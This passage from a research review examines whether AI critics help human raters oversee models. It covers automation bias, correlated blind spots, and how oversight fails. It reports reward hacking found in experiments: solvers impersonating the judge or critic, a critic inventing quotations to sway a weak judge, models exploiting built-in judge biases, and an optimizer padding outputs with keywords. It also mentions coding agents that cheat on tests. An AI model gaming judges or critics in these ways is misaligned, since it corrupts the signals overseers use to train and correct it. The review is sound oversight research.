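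In another test, which bears on the failure with competition code, OpenAI gave the reviewer code with problems that people had already confirmed, and varied how much computing it could use. Even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. But as its computing was reduced, its detection rate fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Like the natural errors in the CriticGPT study, these problems had all been identified by people, so the test can't show how well the reviewer finds flaws that people miss.

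Raters would find such a tool harder to use than programmers do. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge the reviewer's comments on code they didn't maintain. She had sometimes thought a comment on her own old code was wrong, and only realized after an hour's study that it was right. A rater with ten minutes would probably have dismissed such a comment and approved the bug.

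### Transcripts too long to read

AI agents carry out tasks in dozens or hundreds of steps. To judge their work, a rater may have to read the transcript, which records everything the agent did. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examines failed transcripts from agents that search for information. These average 65,100 tokens, so reading one at 250 words a minute would take more than three hours.

In one study, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, first read each transcript and suggested a few places where the agent might have gone wrong. A human annotator then checked each suggestion and could move, relabel or discard it. *Failure as a Process* (2026) used the same model to draft notes on 1,794 coding transcripts with more than 63,000 steps in total, and two people then reviewed and finalized the notes. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), experts saw the model's suspected errors in red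 and could accept, reject or edit them.

These projects used critiques to label research data, not to collect ratings for training, but raters of long transcripts would face much the same task. People can check a suggested error much faster than they can search three hours of text for one. But if both the model and the reviewer miss an error, the finished data will record that step as sound. Suggestions can also influence the reviewer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks, a model's suggestions didn't make people faster but did shift their labels toward the model's. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) avoided this by hiding the AI judge's output from its human reviewers, who spent 8 to 12 minutes on each transcript.

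Even trained people often disagree about errors in long transcripts. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators independently inspected 1,373 steps from 50 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.538 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. The researchers counted a step as an error only if all three had marked it and given evidence.

Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, trained a critic for coding transcripts. They started with pairs of transcripts in which an agent had succeeded once and failed once at the same task. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, compared the two attempts and explained what had made the difference. Their own 30-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate some 10,000 of these explanations. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on over 100,000 more transcripts, earning +1 when its verdict matched the result of automated tests and −1 when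 it didn't.

| Critic | Correct verdicts | Failed runs recognized | Successful runs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | Under 1% | 85% |
| After imitating explanations | 66% | 62% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 64% | 85% |

Because 66% of the runs in the test set had succeeded, a critic that called every run a success would have scored 66%. The trained critic's 78% is a useful but modest improvement on that. It approved 36% of the failed runs, and nearly one in five of the runs it approved had failed. Hu and Chong also left out transcripts of more than 64,000 tokens, and the average transcript in *SearchAuditor* is slightly longer than that. All their transcripts came from one coding model in one agent framework, so the critic may do worse with other models or frameworks.

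Hu and Chong didn't test the critic with human raters. Raters would depend more on its explanation than on its verdict, because they would use the explanation to decide what to check. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct verdicts, so a correct verdict with a wrong explanation could earn full reward. Hu and Chong plan to examine whether the critic's explanations are coherent and based on evidence.

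### Training with a critic in the loop

The experiments with raters measure how many flaws people find, on the assumption that training on better ratings produces a better model. McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal test would be to train one model on critic-assisted ratings and another on unassisted ones, then compare the code they write. They didn't run it because of the cost. They also write that the assumption could fail because critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and a consistent bias in the ratings can degrade training.

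Their experiments also did not train a policy on the assisted ratings. A policy trained this way gains from any flaw that both the critic and the rater miss. No published study appears to have measured, with human raters, whether critiques still help during such training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, nonetheless includes showing raters AI-written critiques among its methods. It adds that raters may be unable to tell whether a critique is accurate, and suggests using further AI assistance to critique the critique.

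Critiques can improve models when no rater is involved. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small critics that advised six larger coding agents raised the share of problems they solved by 5.6 to 16.0%. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that training a stronger model on selected critiques from a weaker one improved it. So even a weak critic can provide useful information. But these models improved by following the advice, whereas a policy trained on ratings can also score higher by writing flaws the critic doesn't notice.

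Two 2026 experiments trained models against AI judges, which is closer to that situation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason before deciding did much better than models trained against simpler judges, but they did so by learning to write adversarial outputs that exploited the judging. These outputs also scored high on standard benchmarks with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

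Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, included a critic in training. One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both to solve competition-style math problems and to criticize the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution after reading the critique. The solver got a higher reward when the judge accepted its solution, and the critic got a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

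Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell, and most of its solutions came to include text impersonating the judge or the critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept its gains. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when a program checked the answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between having no critic and having the program. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more to a developer without an answer key, who couldn't tell when to stop training.

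The critic helped only under certain conditions. When Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of critiques, the critic soon won almost every time by writing long ones, which the judge favored. They therefore set limits of up to 150 words, but these also prevent the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. In preliminary trials, critics that stayed fixed while the solver trained did no better than no critic. Giving raters the same critic for a whole training run may therefore offer little lasting protection, though these trials used an AI judge and covered only mathematics.

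Using human raters would make continual updates harder. Kenton and colleagues could get eight verdicts from their judge on every solution, far more than people could supply. A developer would need to train a reward model to stand in for the assisted raters, and to collect new ratings to update it each time the policy and the critic changed.

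## Do raters keep their own judgement once they see an AI's opinion?

Raters often don't keep their own judgement once they see an AI's opinion. Those who can see a model's answer tend to do better on the items it gets right and worse on the items it gets wrong, where a developer most needs a second opinion. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over one's own correct judgement. Radiologists showed it when they followed wrong suggestions about mammograms. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that raters "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would cancel the benefit of having a person involved. How much people defer depends partly on what the assistant shows them.

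### What a person adds to a model

A person and a model are complementary if together they judge better than either does alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measure the potential for this with two quantities. The opportunity is the share of items on which the person is right and the model is wrong. The risk is the share on which the model is right and the person is wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score

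model's accuracy + opportunity

and would beat the better of the two by whichever is smaller, the opportunity or the risk.

Raters' average accuracy can rise while their opportunity to correct the model shrinks. In an invented example, a model judges 100 outputs and gets 70 right. A rater judges the same outputs, first without help and then after seeing the model's answers.

| | Without help | With help |
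|---|---|---|
| Rater is right where the model is right (70 outputs) | 45 | 60 |
| Rater is right where the model is wrong (30 outputs) | 15 | 6 |
| Rater's accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| Both are wrong | 15% | 24% |
| Accuracy of a perfect chooser between them | 85% | 76% |

With the assistant, the rater corrects six of the model's 30 errors, down from 15. The rater and the model both misjudge the other 24 outputs, so those will get the wrong rating whichever verdict the developer uses. A developer who looked only at the rater's accuracy would miss this and adopt the assistant.

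Shi and colleagues also measure how far the errors overlap beyond what chance would produce:

excess joint error = share both get wrong − (share the person gets wrong × share the model gets wrong)

Without help, the rater in the example is wrong on 40% of outputs and the model on 30%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 12% of outputs. Both are wrong on 15%, an excess of 3 points. With help, the excess is almost 14 points.

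### A test on 3,957 items

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets and included factual questions, possibly deceptive chatbot messages, and household tasks that a robot should either carry out or refuse. Three people judged each item without help, three with one kind of help, and three with another. Each group's most common answer counted as its answer.

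Unaided groups were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so someone who always picked the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. The 12.7% is probably higher than it would be on ordinary rating work, because the researchers looked for tasks on which models and people both make mistakes. They rejected several safety benchmarks because models already scored above 95% on them.

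People also complemented a model better than a second model did. On a scale where 0 means two judges' successes are unrelated and 1 means they succeed on the same items, people and models scored 0.41, while Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.60 with each other. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall. For example, people refused 48 unsafe robot tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people would have accepted.

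Both kinds of help reduced this advantage. In one, Sonnet listed up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason, without indicating which was most likely. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater, who could edit everything. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's other figures.

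| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Pre-filled subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items, without → with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Accuracy of a perfect chooser | 78% → 72% | 77% → 71% |
| Excess joint error | 9 → 14 points | 10 → 16 points |

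The pattern in the invented example also occurred in practice with the pre-filled subtasks, where average accuracy rose by two points and corrections fell by two-fifths.

The results on unsafe robot plans matter most for training, because a wrong answer there means approving something harmful. Unaided groups refused 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for groups shown candidate answers and 84.9% for groups given pre-filled subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans improved with the model's help, so aided raters accepted more plans of both kinds.

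Raters often deferred to Sonnet even when its list included the correct answer. On the deception items, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was correct, raters who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time. In one of these items, a chatbot told a user that people of their demographic were less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Two of the three who saw Sonnet's candidates called it honest, although the list included the correct reading.

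On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people who were supposed to contribute what the model lacked mostly reviewed its answers.

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. But the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of hard factual questions, for which Sonnet wrote its suggestions without access to a search engine.

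Shi and colleagues describe the comparisons between conditions as observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that people were assigned at random. Some groups of raters were also small. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks unaided, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted conditions, so a few unusually careful people could explain part of the difference between these conditions. Each kind of help came from a different model, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

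Both kinds of help also gave raters possible answers, rather than a critique with objections to check. Raters may resist a critique more easily than a ready-made answer, but a critique that raises no objections could work like a verdict that the output is fine. The study didn't test either possibility.

### Choosing whose answer to use

If people and models make different mistakes, a developer can keep their judgments separate and choose between them afterwards. This worked in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study by Google DeepMind researchers. They had a model with web search check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, 50 times each, and used the share of runs that agreed as the model's confidence. The model alone was right 87.7% of the time, while the majority vote of groups of online workers was right 80.6% of the time.

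The workers were right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, and the model was right on 60.5%. Giving those sentences to the workers and the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Shi and colleagues tried the same idea on their safety tasks with 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of rater. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below using the more accurate of the two sources alone. Three of the rules, based on the model's consistency or on the content of the question, all missed the same 59% of available human corrections on the safety and deception tasks, compared with only 3 or 4% on the other tasks.

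Rules that send an item to a person only when the model is unsure will miss the items it gets confidently wrong. On the unsafe robot plans, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in 39 cases where the human group was right. A hidden flaw that the model misses every time would also never reach a person.

### Where people and a model did better together

Human–AI teams often do worse than the better of the two working alone, according to a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues cited in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The exceptions tend to occur when people are better than the AI at the task, or when the AI handles only part of it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported a well-known exception, in which people who could chat with an unreliable assistant did better than both the assistant alone and their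 own unaided attempts.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence on checking work under time pressure in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, because they assigned people at random. A court grants a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond. Lawyers at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes on average to check whether such a case meets more than a dozen legal requirements. In a sample of 92 cases requesting default judgment, the court rejected none on the requirements the researchers studied, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

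The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the reviews used an assistant that labeled each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied", explained why, and linked to the exact quotation or table in the case file. With the assistant, students were 5.3 points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time.

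Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The study's figures imply that unaided students caught 67 of 89 defects and assisted students caught 75, so the false approval rate fell from about 25% to 16%. Six of the eight extra catches involved one requirement, that the plaintiff not ask for more money than in the original complaint. The numbers are too small to conclude much about any other type of defect.

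Assisted students were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Assisted students followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly, though they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

Several conditions favored the court assistant. It was right 87 to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, whereas Shi and colleagues' models were wrong on about a third of items. The answer was also usually a date, an address or an amount in about 55 pages, so a student could check the highlighted line much faster than they could search for the answer. A rater can't look up whether a chatbot's message is deceptive in this way. The documents also hadn't been optimized to pass review by the students or the assistant, as a policy's outputs would be.

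### Planting mistakes in the advice

Developers can directly measure how much raters defer to an AI by planting errors in its advice. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with its rationale, rated how much they agreed with it, and could change their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

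The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. When the planted score was too high, the equivalent of a critic overlooking a flaw, they caught 51%. These detection rates probably overstate how well the experts would catch an AI's real mistakes, because the researchers left out errors that couldn't be verified from the video.

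In a study by Dong and colleagues, experts scored videos before seeing an AI's scores. They rarely changed their own scores afterwards, revising 21% where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Committing to a score first may have protected them from bad advice, but it may also have made them ignore good advice. On the scores the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's view. Some of this gain could come from having a second look, because the study had no group that scored the videos twice without AI.

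The AI also caught a mistake that all 12 experts had missed. The narrator of a biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. The experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one wrote that they didn't know enough to judge it. A rater who always trusted her own view over the AI's would have let the error through. Planted advice should therefore include correct objections as well as wrong ones, so that the test also identifies raters who ignore good advice.

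### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* gives the most detailed comparison of displays. The researchers divided online workers into ten groups. One group checked sentences without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work: its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

On the 280 low-confidence sentences, workers who saw only the search results and quotations were more accurate than workers without help. When the AI's verdict, which they weren't shown, was right, they scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Also showing workers the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but lowered it to significantly below the unaided level where the AI was wrong. These gains and losses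 roughly cancelled out.

Search results without selected quotations had no detectable effect, so the benefit seems to come from having the AI find the relevant passage. Raters can check a quotation for themselves, but they mostly just agree with a verdict. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much, even though the interface had warned them in several places that the AI's summary and evidence could be misleading.

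Evidence can mislead too. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study mostly abandoned correct answers when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong one. In the fact-checking study, a program made sure that every quotation appeared on the web page, but nothing guaranteed that the page was reliable or the passage relevant. A critique of code can similarly quote the line that fails, or give an input that makes it fail, without offering an overall judgment.

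Withholding the AI's verdict can also lead raters to miss a correct answer. One factual question in Shi and colleagues' study asked for a Danish film director with a particular birth year. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the three raters saw only its pre-filled subtasks. Each started from a different suggestion and ended up with a different wrong director.

### Arguments for and against several answers

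An assistant can also give arguments for and against each option without recommending one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* with 450 people who had to report illegal social media posts under the correct provision of German law. One group saw a single suggested provision with a short justification, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no AI help.

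When the AI was wrong, people who saw the arguments chose the correct provision 74.0% of the time, compared with 46.0% for those who saw a single suggestion. They did better even though the researchers had given the wrong provision the stronger supporting arguments. The advantage was largest when the wrong provision was a plausible near miss. When the AI was right, people who saw the single suggestion did slightly better, at 86.7% against 82.0%, though the difference could be due to chance.

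People took longer to decide with the arguments, with a median of about 236 seconds per decision against 204, and their written explanations of their choice didn't improve. Sekwenz and colleagues mainly compare the arguments with the single suggestion, so the 74% doesn't show that people did better with the arguments than they would have done alone.

Shi and colleagues also showed raters several candidate answers with reasons, but raters rarely found the right one when Sonnet preferred another. Unlike their list, the legal interface also gave arguments against each option. The tasks differed too, so we can't tell from this comparison which feature matters.

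### Judging first and hiding confidence

Asking raters for a verdict before they see any advice forces them to think about the output themselves. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which similar steps reduced over-reliance, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing it on confidently wrong answers. The experts in the teaching-video study worked in this order, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first.

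The main drawback is the extra time raters need to judge an output unaided before reading the advice. In return, the developer gets one verdict from before the advice and one from after. Suppose a rater rejects an output, reads a critique that finds no problems, and then approves it. Her objection is lost if the developer records only the final verdict. With both on record, the developer can send such reversals to another rater or, on items with known answers, count how often raters drop correct objections after reading the advice.

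Hiding the model's confidence seems to help less. In the fact-checking study, workers relied too much on a verdict shown with a confidence score, while the effect of a verdict alone narrowly missed statistical significance. When the display also included the AI's reasoning, workers over-relied on it with or without the score. Shi and colleagues hid Sonnet's confidence and shuffled its candidates, but raters still corrected far fewer of its errors.

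A display that works for new raters may not work for experienced ones. When the fact-checking researchers later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Workers who saw the full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, were now less accurate than those without help. Developers who give raters an assistant would need to keep a group working without it to notice when it starts to reduce accuracy.

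## Can the critique model itself be fooled or gamed?

A policy can learn to write answers whose flaws a critic misses, and a critic trained on raters' approval can learn to write objections that convince them, whether true or not. A critic can also lead raters to reject good answers, or push all the raters toward the same mistake. Researchers have seen most of these problems in experiments, though usually with an AI model in place of the human rater.

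### Blind spots the critic shares

Developers often build the critic and the policy from the same model. McAleese and colleagues started every version of CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Saunders and colleagues used a single model both to answer and to critique. A critic built in either way will probably miss mistakes that the policy doesn't recognize when answering. For example, a model that has learned incorrectly what a library function returns may write code that relies on the error, then find nothing wrong when reviewing it.

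The critic and the rater can also miss the same flaws, for instance because a bug deep in a long program is hard for both to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater misses 40% of hidden flaws, the critic misses 30%, and the rater accepts every valid critique. If their misses are unrelated, 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the flaws get past both. If the misses are correlated, the share is

0.12 + correlation × √(0.24 × 0.21)

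where 0.24 is 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7.

| Correlation between misses | Flaws that get past both | Flaws that only the critic catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.6, about twice as many flaws get through as when the misses are unrelated. With these rates, the correlation can't go much above 0.8, because at that point the rater misses everything the critic misses. For comparison, Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and models' errors on their safety tasks.

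The table assumes the critic misses 30% of errors, but a critic that shares the policy's misconceptions will miss more of the policy's errors. If it misses 60% of them, 24% get past both the critic and the rater, even if their misses are independent.

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Sharing a developer raised that figure by only about two points, and accuracy had a larger effect. The paper's regression estimates that the figure would be about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, sharing a developer or a basic design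 mattered more than accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether such similarity affects grading in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine models, working without an answer key, judged free-text answers from 39 models. The researchers measured how similar each judge was to each answering model with a version of Cohen's kappa that also accounts for which wrong option a model favors and how strongly. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

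Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the group, the more alike its members' mistakes were. They note that these are correlations and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) extends the finding to work graded against rubrics, reporting correlated errors between two kinds of automated judge, even with each vendor's more expensive models.

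The evidence is more mixed on whether judges favor their own output. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores, but weaker Claude models showed almost no bias and a small Llama model scored its own lower. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of self-preference among recent judges. Shared mistakes are therefore a better-supported reason than favoritism to distrust a critic related to the policy.

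### Objections that persuade

CriticGPT learned from a reward model fitted to contractors' rankings of critiques, so its training rewarded critiques that contractors would rank highly. McAleese and colleagues warn that style influences such rankings. Contractors also tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment on math problems, the critic earned reward for rejected solutions. It learned to point out steps the solver really had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to under 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed, routinely inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Kenton and colleagues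 say that a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues also found a critic exploiting its judge with spurious objections.

A human rater could catch an invented quotation by searching the answer for it, but a rater with five minutes per task is more like the weakened judge than the ordinary one.

Training a critic by rewarding it when the judge reaches the correct verdict is also difficult. Kenton and colleagues tried this on problems with known answers, and the critic improved only slowly. When they trained the same model to mark solutions right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. So the model could learn to recognize errors but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

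### False alarms

McAleese and colleagues' training method lowered the rate of false alarms in model-written critiques, but they still call the rate "quite high". *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements.

Raters who believe a critic's false alarms mark down good answers, and raters who have seen too many false alarms start to dismiss valid critiques as well. Continuing the invented example, suppose the rater wrongly rejects 10% of good answers when working alone, and the critic raises a false alarm about 20% of good answers. The last column shows the training signal, which is 1 minus both error rates, as in the earlier arithmetic on random errors.

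| | Flawed answers approved | Good answers rejected | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 40% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Unrelated misses, rater sees through false alarms | 12% | 10% | 0.78 |
| Unrelated misses, rater believes false alarms | 12% | 28% | 0.60 |
| Correlation of 0.6, rater believes false alarms | 25% | 28% | 0.47 |
| Correlation of 0.6, rater dismisses all false alarms and half the valid critiques | 33% | 10% | 0.57 |

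When the critic tends to miss the same flaws as the rater, and the rater trusts the critic, the ratings give a weaker signal than they would without a critic, even though the rater approves far fewer flawed answers. The critic would be worth using in that case only if it raised false alarms about fewer than 16% of good answers.

A developer can reduce false alarms by showing raters only the most promising critiques. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized tasks whose critiques their reward model scored highly, reviewers found more real problems and fewer invented ones.

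### One bias in every rating

If one of 40 raters dislikes recursion, a technique in which a function calls itself, and rejects every program that uses it, those programs lose 2.5% of their approvals. If a critique model flags recursion as a flaw and raters agree half the time, those programs lose up to half their approvals, and training will steer the policy away from a sound technique.

Hiring more raters helps less when they all read the same critic. If the errors of n raters have an average correlation of ρ, the raters provide as much information as

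n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. If a shared critic produced the same correlation among human raters, 40 of them would be worth about 4.4.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built consistent biases into an AI judge. Each answer received an ordinary score plus a bonus if it had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two kinds of task, with four biases for each. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, and its total score kept rising while its ordinary score stalled or fell. In the other two, the favored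 feature was probably too rare for the model to discover. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

The model began exploiting a bias sooner when the favored feature was already more common in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, where the favored words were slightly more common in good answers than in poor ones, it began to exploit the bonus for those words at around step 116 of training. On the health questions, where good answers used the favored words less, it took until about step 460. There were only six runs, but if the pattern holds, a policy will be quickest to exploit the biases that most resemble good judgment. A critic that always objects to uncommented code might be an example, since careful programmers do write comments.

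The bias Wang and colleagues studied directly affected the reward. A critic's bias would probably have a smaller effect, because raters would follow the critic only some of the time.

### Answers that draw no complaint

Training can also reduce the critic's objections without making the answers better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimizer that rewrote a system's instructions to raise its score with an AI judge. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain terms, and the optimizer exploited this by wrapping every explanation in a standard passage full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the passage added nothing of substance. Some text is also written to steer an automated judge directly.

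Something similar happened to the judge in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic. The judge model never changed, but as the solver trained against it, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. If a policy had the same effect on a critic, raters would see shorter critiques with fewer objections, and the developer might conclude that the answers were improving. But a policy that has learned what the critic overlooks would also draw fewer objections.

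### Remedies and their limits

Using a critic from a different developer is the most obvious way to avoid shared blind spots, but the evidence suggests it helps only modestly. Shi and colleagues' two models, from Anthropic and Google, still had errors correlated at 0.60. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. GPT-4.1's high scores for the adversarial outputs in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* suggest that exploits can carry over too.

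*Chain-of-Models* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence. It tested judges on questions with misleading cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one option. A second model from the same family as the judge reversed only a fraction of the cues' effect. A model from another family could reverse more, but the best choice depended on the cue, so a developer would need to know the critic's weakness before choosing a model to compensate for it.

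Running the same critic a second time produces additional findings. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that two reviews from the same model overlapped by 52.2%, meaning that about half of all the defects reported by either review were reported by both. If both reviews reported the same number of defects, the second adds nearly a third more findings, but the overlap figure doesn't show how many of them are real.

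Training a critic on planted flaws, as OpenAI did, means its critiques can be checked against known errors, not just raters' taste. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching the improvement in bug detection with a bigger model alone would have taken about 30 times as much computing in the first stage of training. But planted bugs differ from the errors models make naturally.

Another remedy is to keep retraining the critic as the policy changes. Kenton and colleagues compared versions of their solver and critic from points 5% of training apart. Early in training, the later version of each did better against the same opponent. A critic that stopped training for even a short part of such a run would become less effective against the policy.

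Retraining has drawbacks. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch of training data went to improving the solver. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that a policy trained against a changing reward model has more trouble settling on a stable solution. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that operate computer screens, describes a system that trains its reward model on the policy's latest outputs, which narrows the gap that a policy can exploit. The survey still counts robustness under long training as an open problem. New human ratings and new gold questions can teach the critic only about flaws that someone has noticed.

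Audits by people who haven't seen the critic's comments can reveal where it misleads raters. Hossain and colleagues recommend finding the mistakes that judges share with a small set of trusted examples, and Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model against known answers. These test examples must be separate from those the developer used to tune the critic. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

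A developer who keeps some raters working without the critic can also compare the two groups' ratings. With about 350 outputs per group, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in approval from 70% to 60%. The comparison measures how much the critic changes the ratings, but experts with more time would have to decide which group was right.

### When a critic leaves the rater worse off

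A critic can make a rater approve more flawed answers only if she starts checking less carefully than she would alone. If she checks just as carefully and also accepts the critic's valid objections, she can't approve more flawed answers than before.

Suppose the rater in the example stops looking for flaws whenever the critic flags none. She then misses whatever the critic misses, which is 30% of hidden flaws, compared with the 40% she would miss alone. But training makes the flaws that the critic catches rarer. Out of 100 flawed answers, the critic at first caught 70 and missed 30. Once training has cut the 70 to 35, the critic misses 30 of the remaining 65, or 46%. If her own misses are unrelated to the critic's, the rater would still miss only 40% by working alone, so she now does worse by relying on the critic.

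Similarly, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic helped a weaker AI judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that meets this condition at the start of training may not meet it later.

Automated judges are very good at catching some kinds of cheating. In *EvilGenie* (2025), which tests whether coding agents cheat on programming problems, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm on the clear-cut cases and missed no cheating that the researchers know of. The researchers expect detection to be much harder in large codebases, where other teams have had less success. This kind of cheating is also easier to recognize than a subtle error in honest-looking work.

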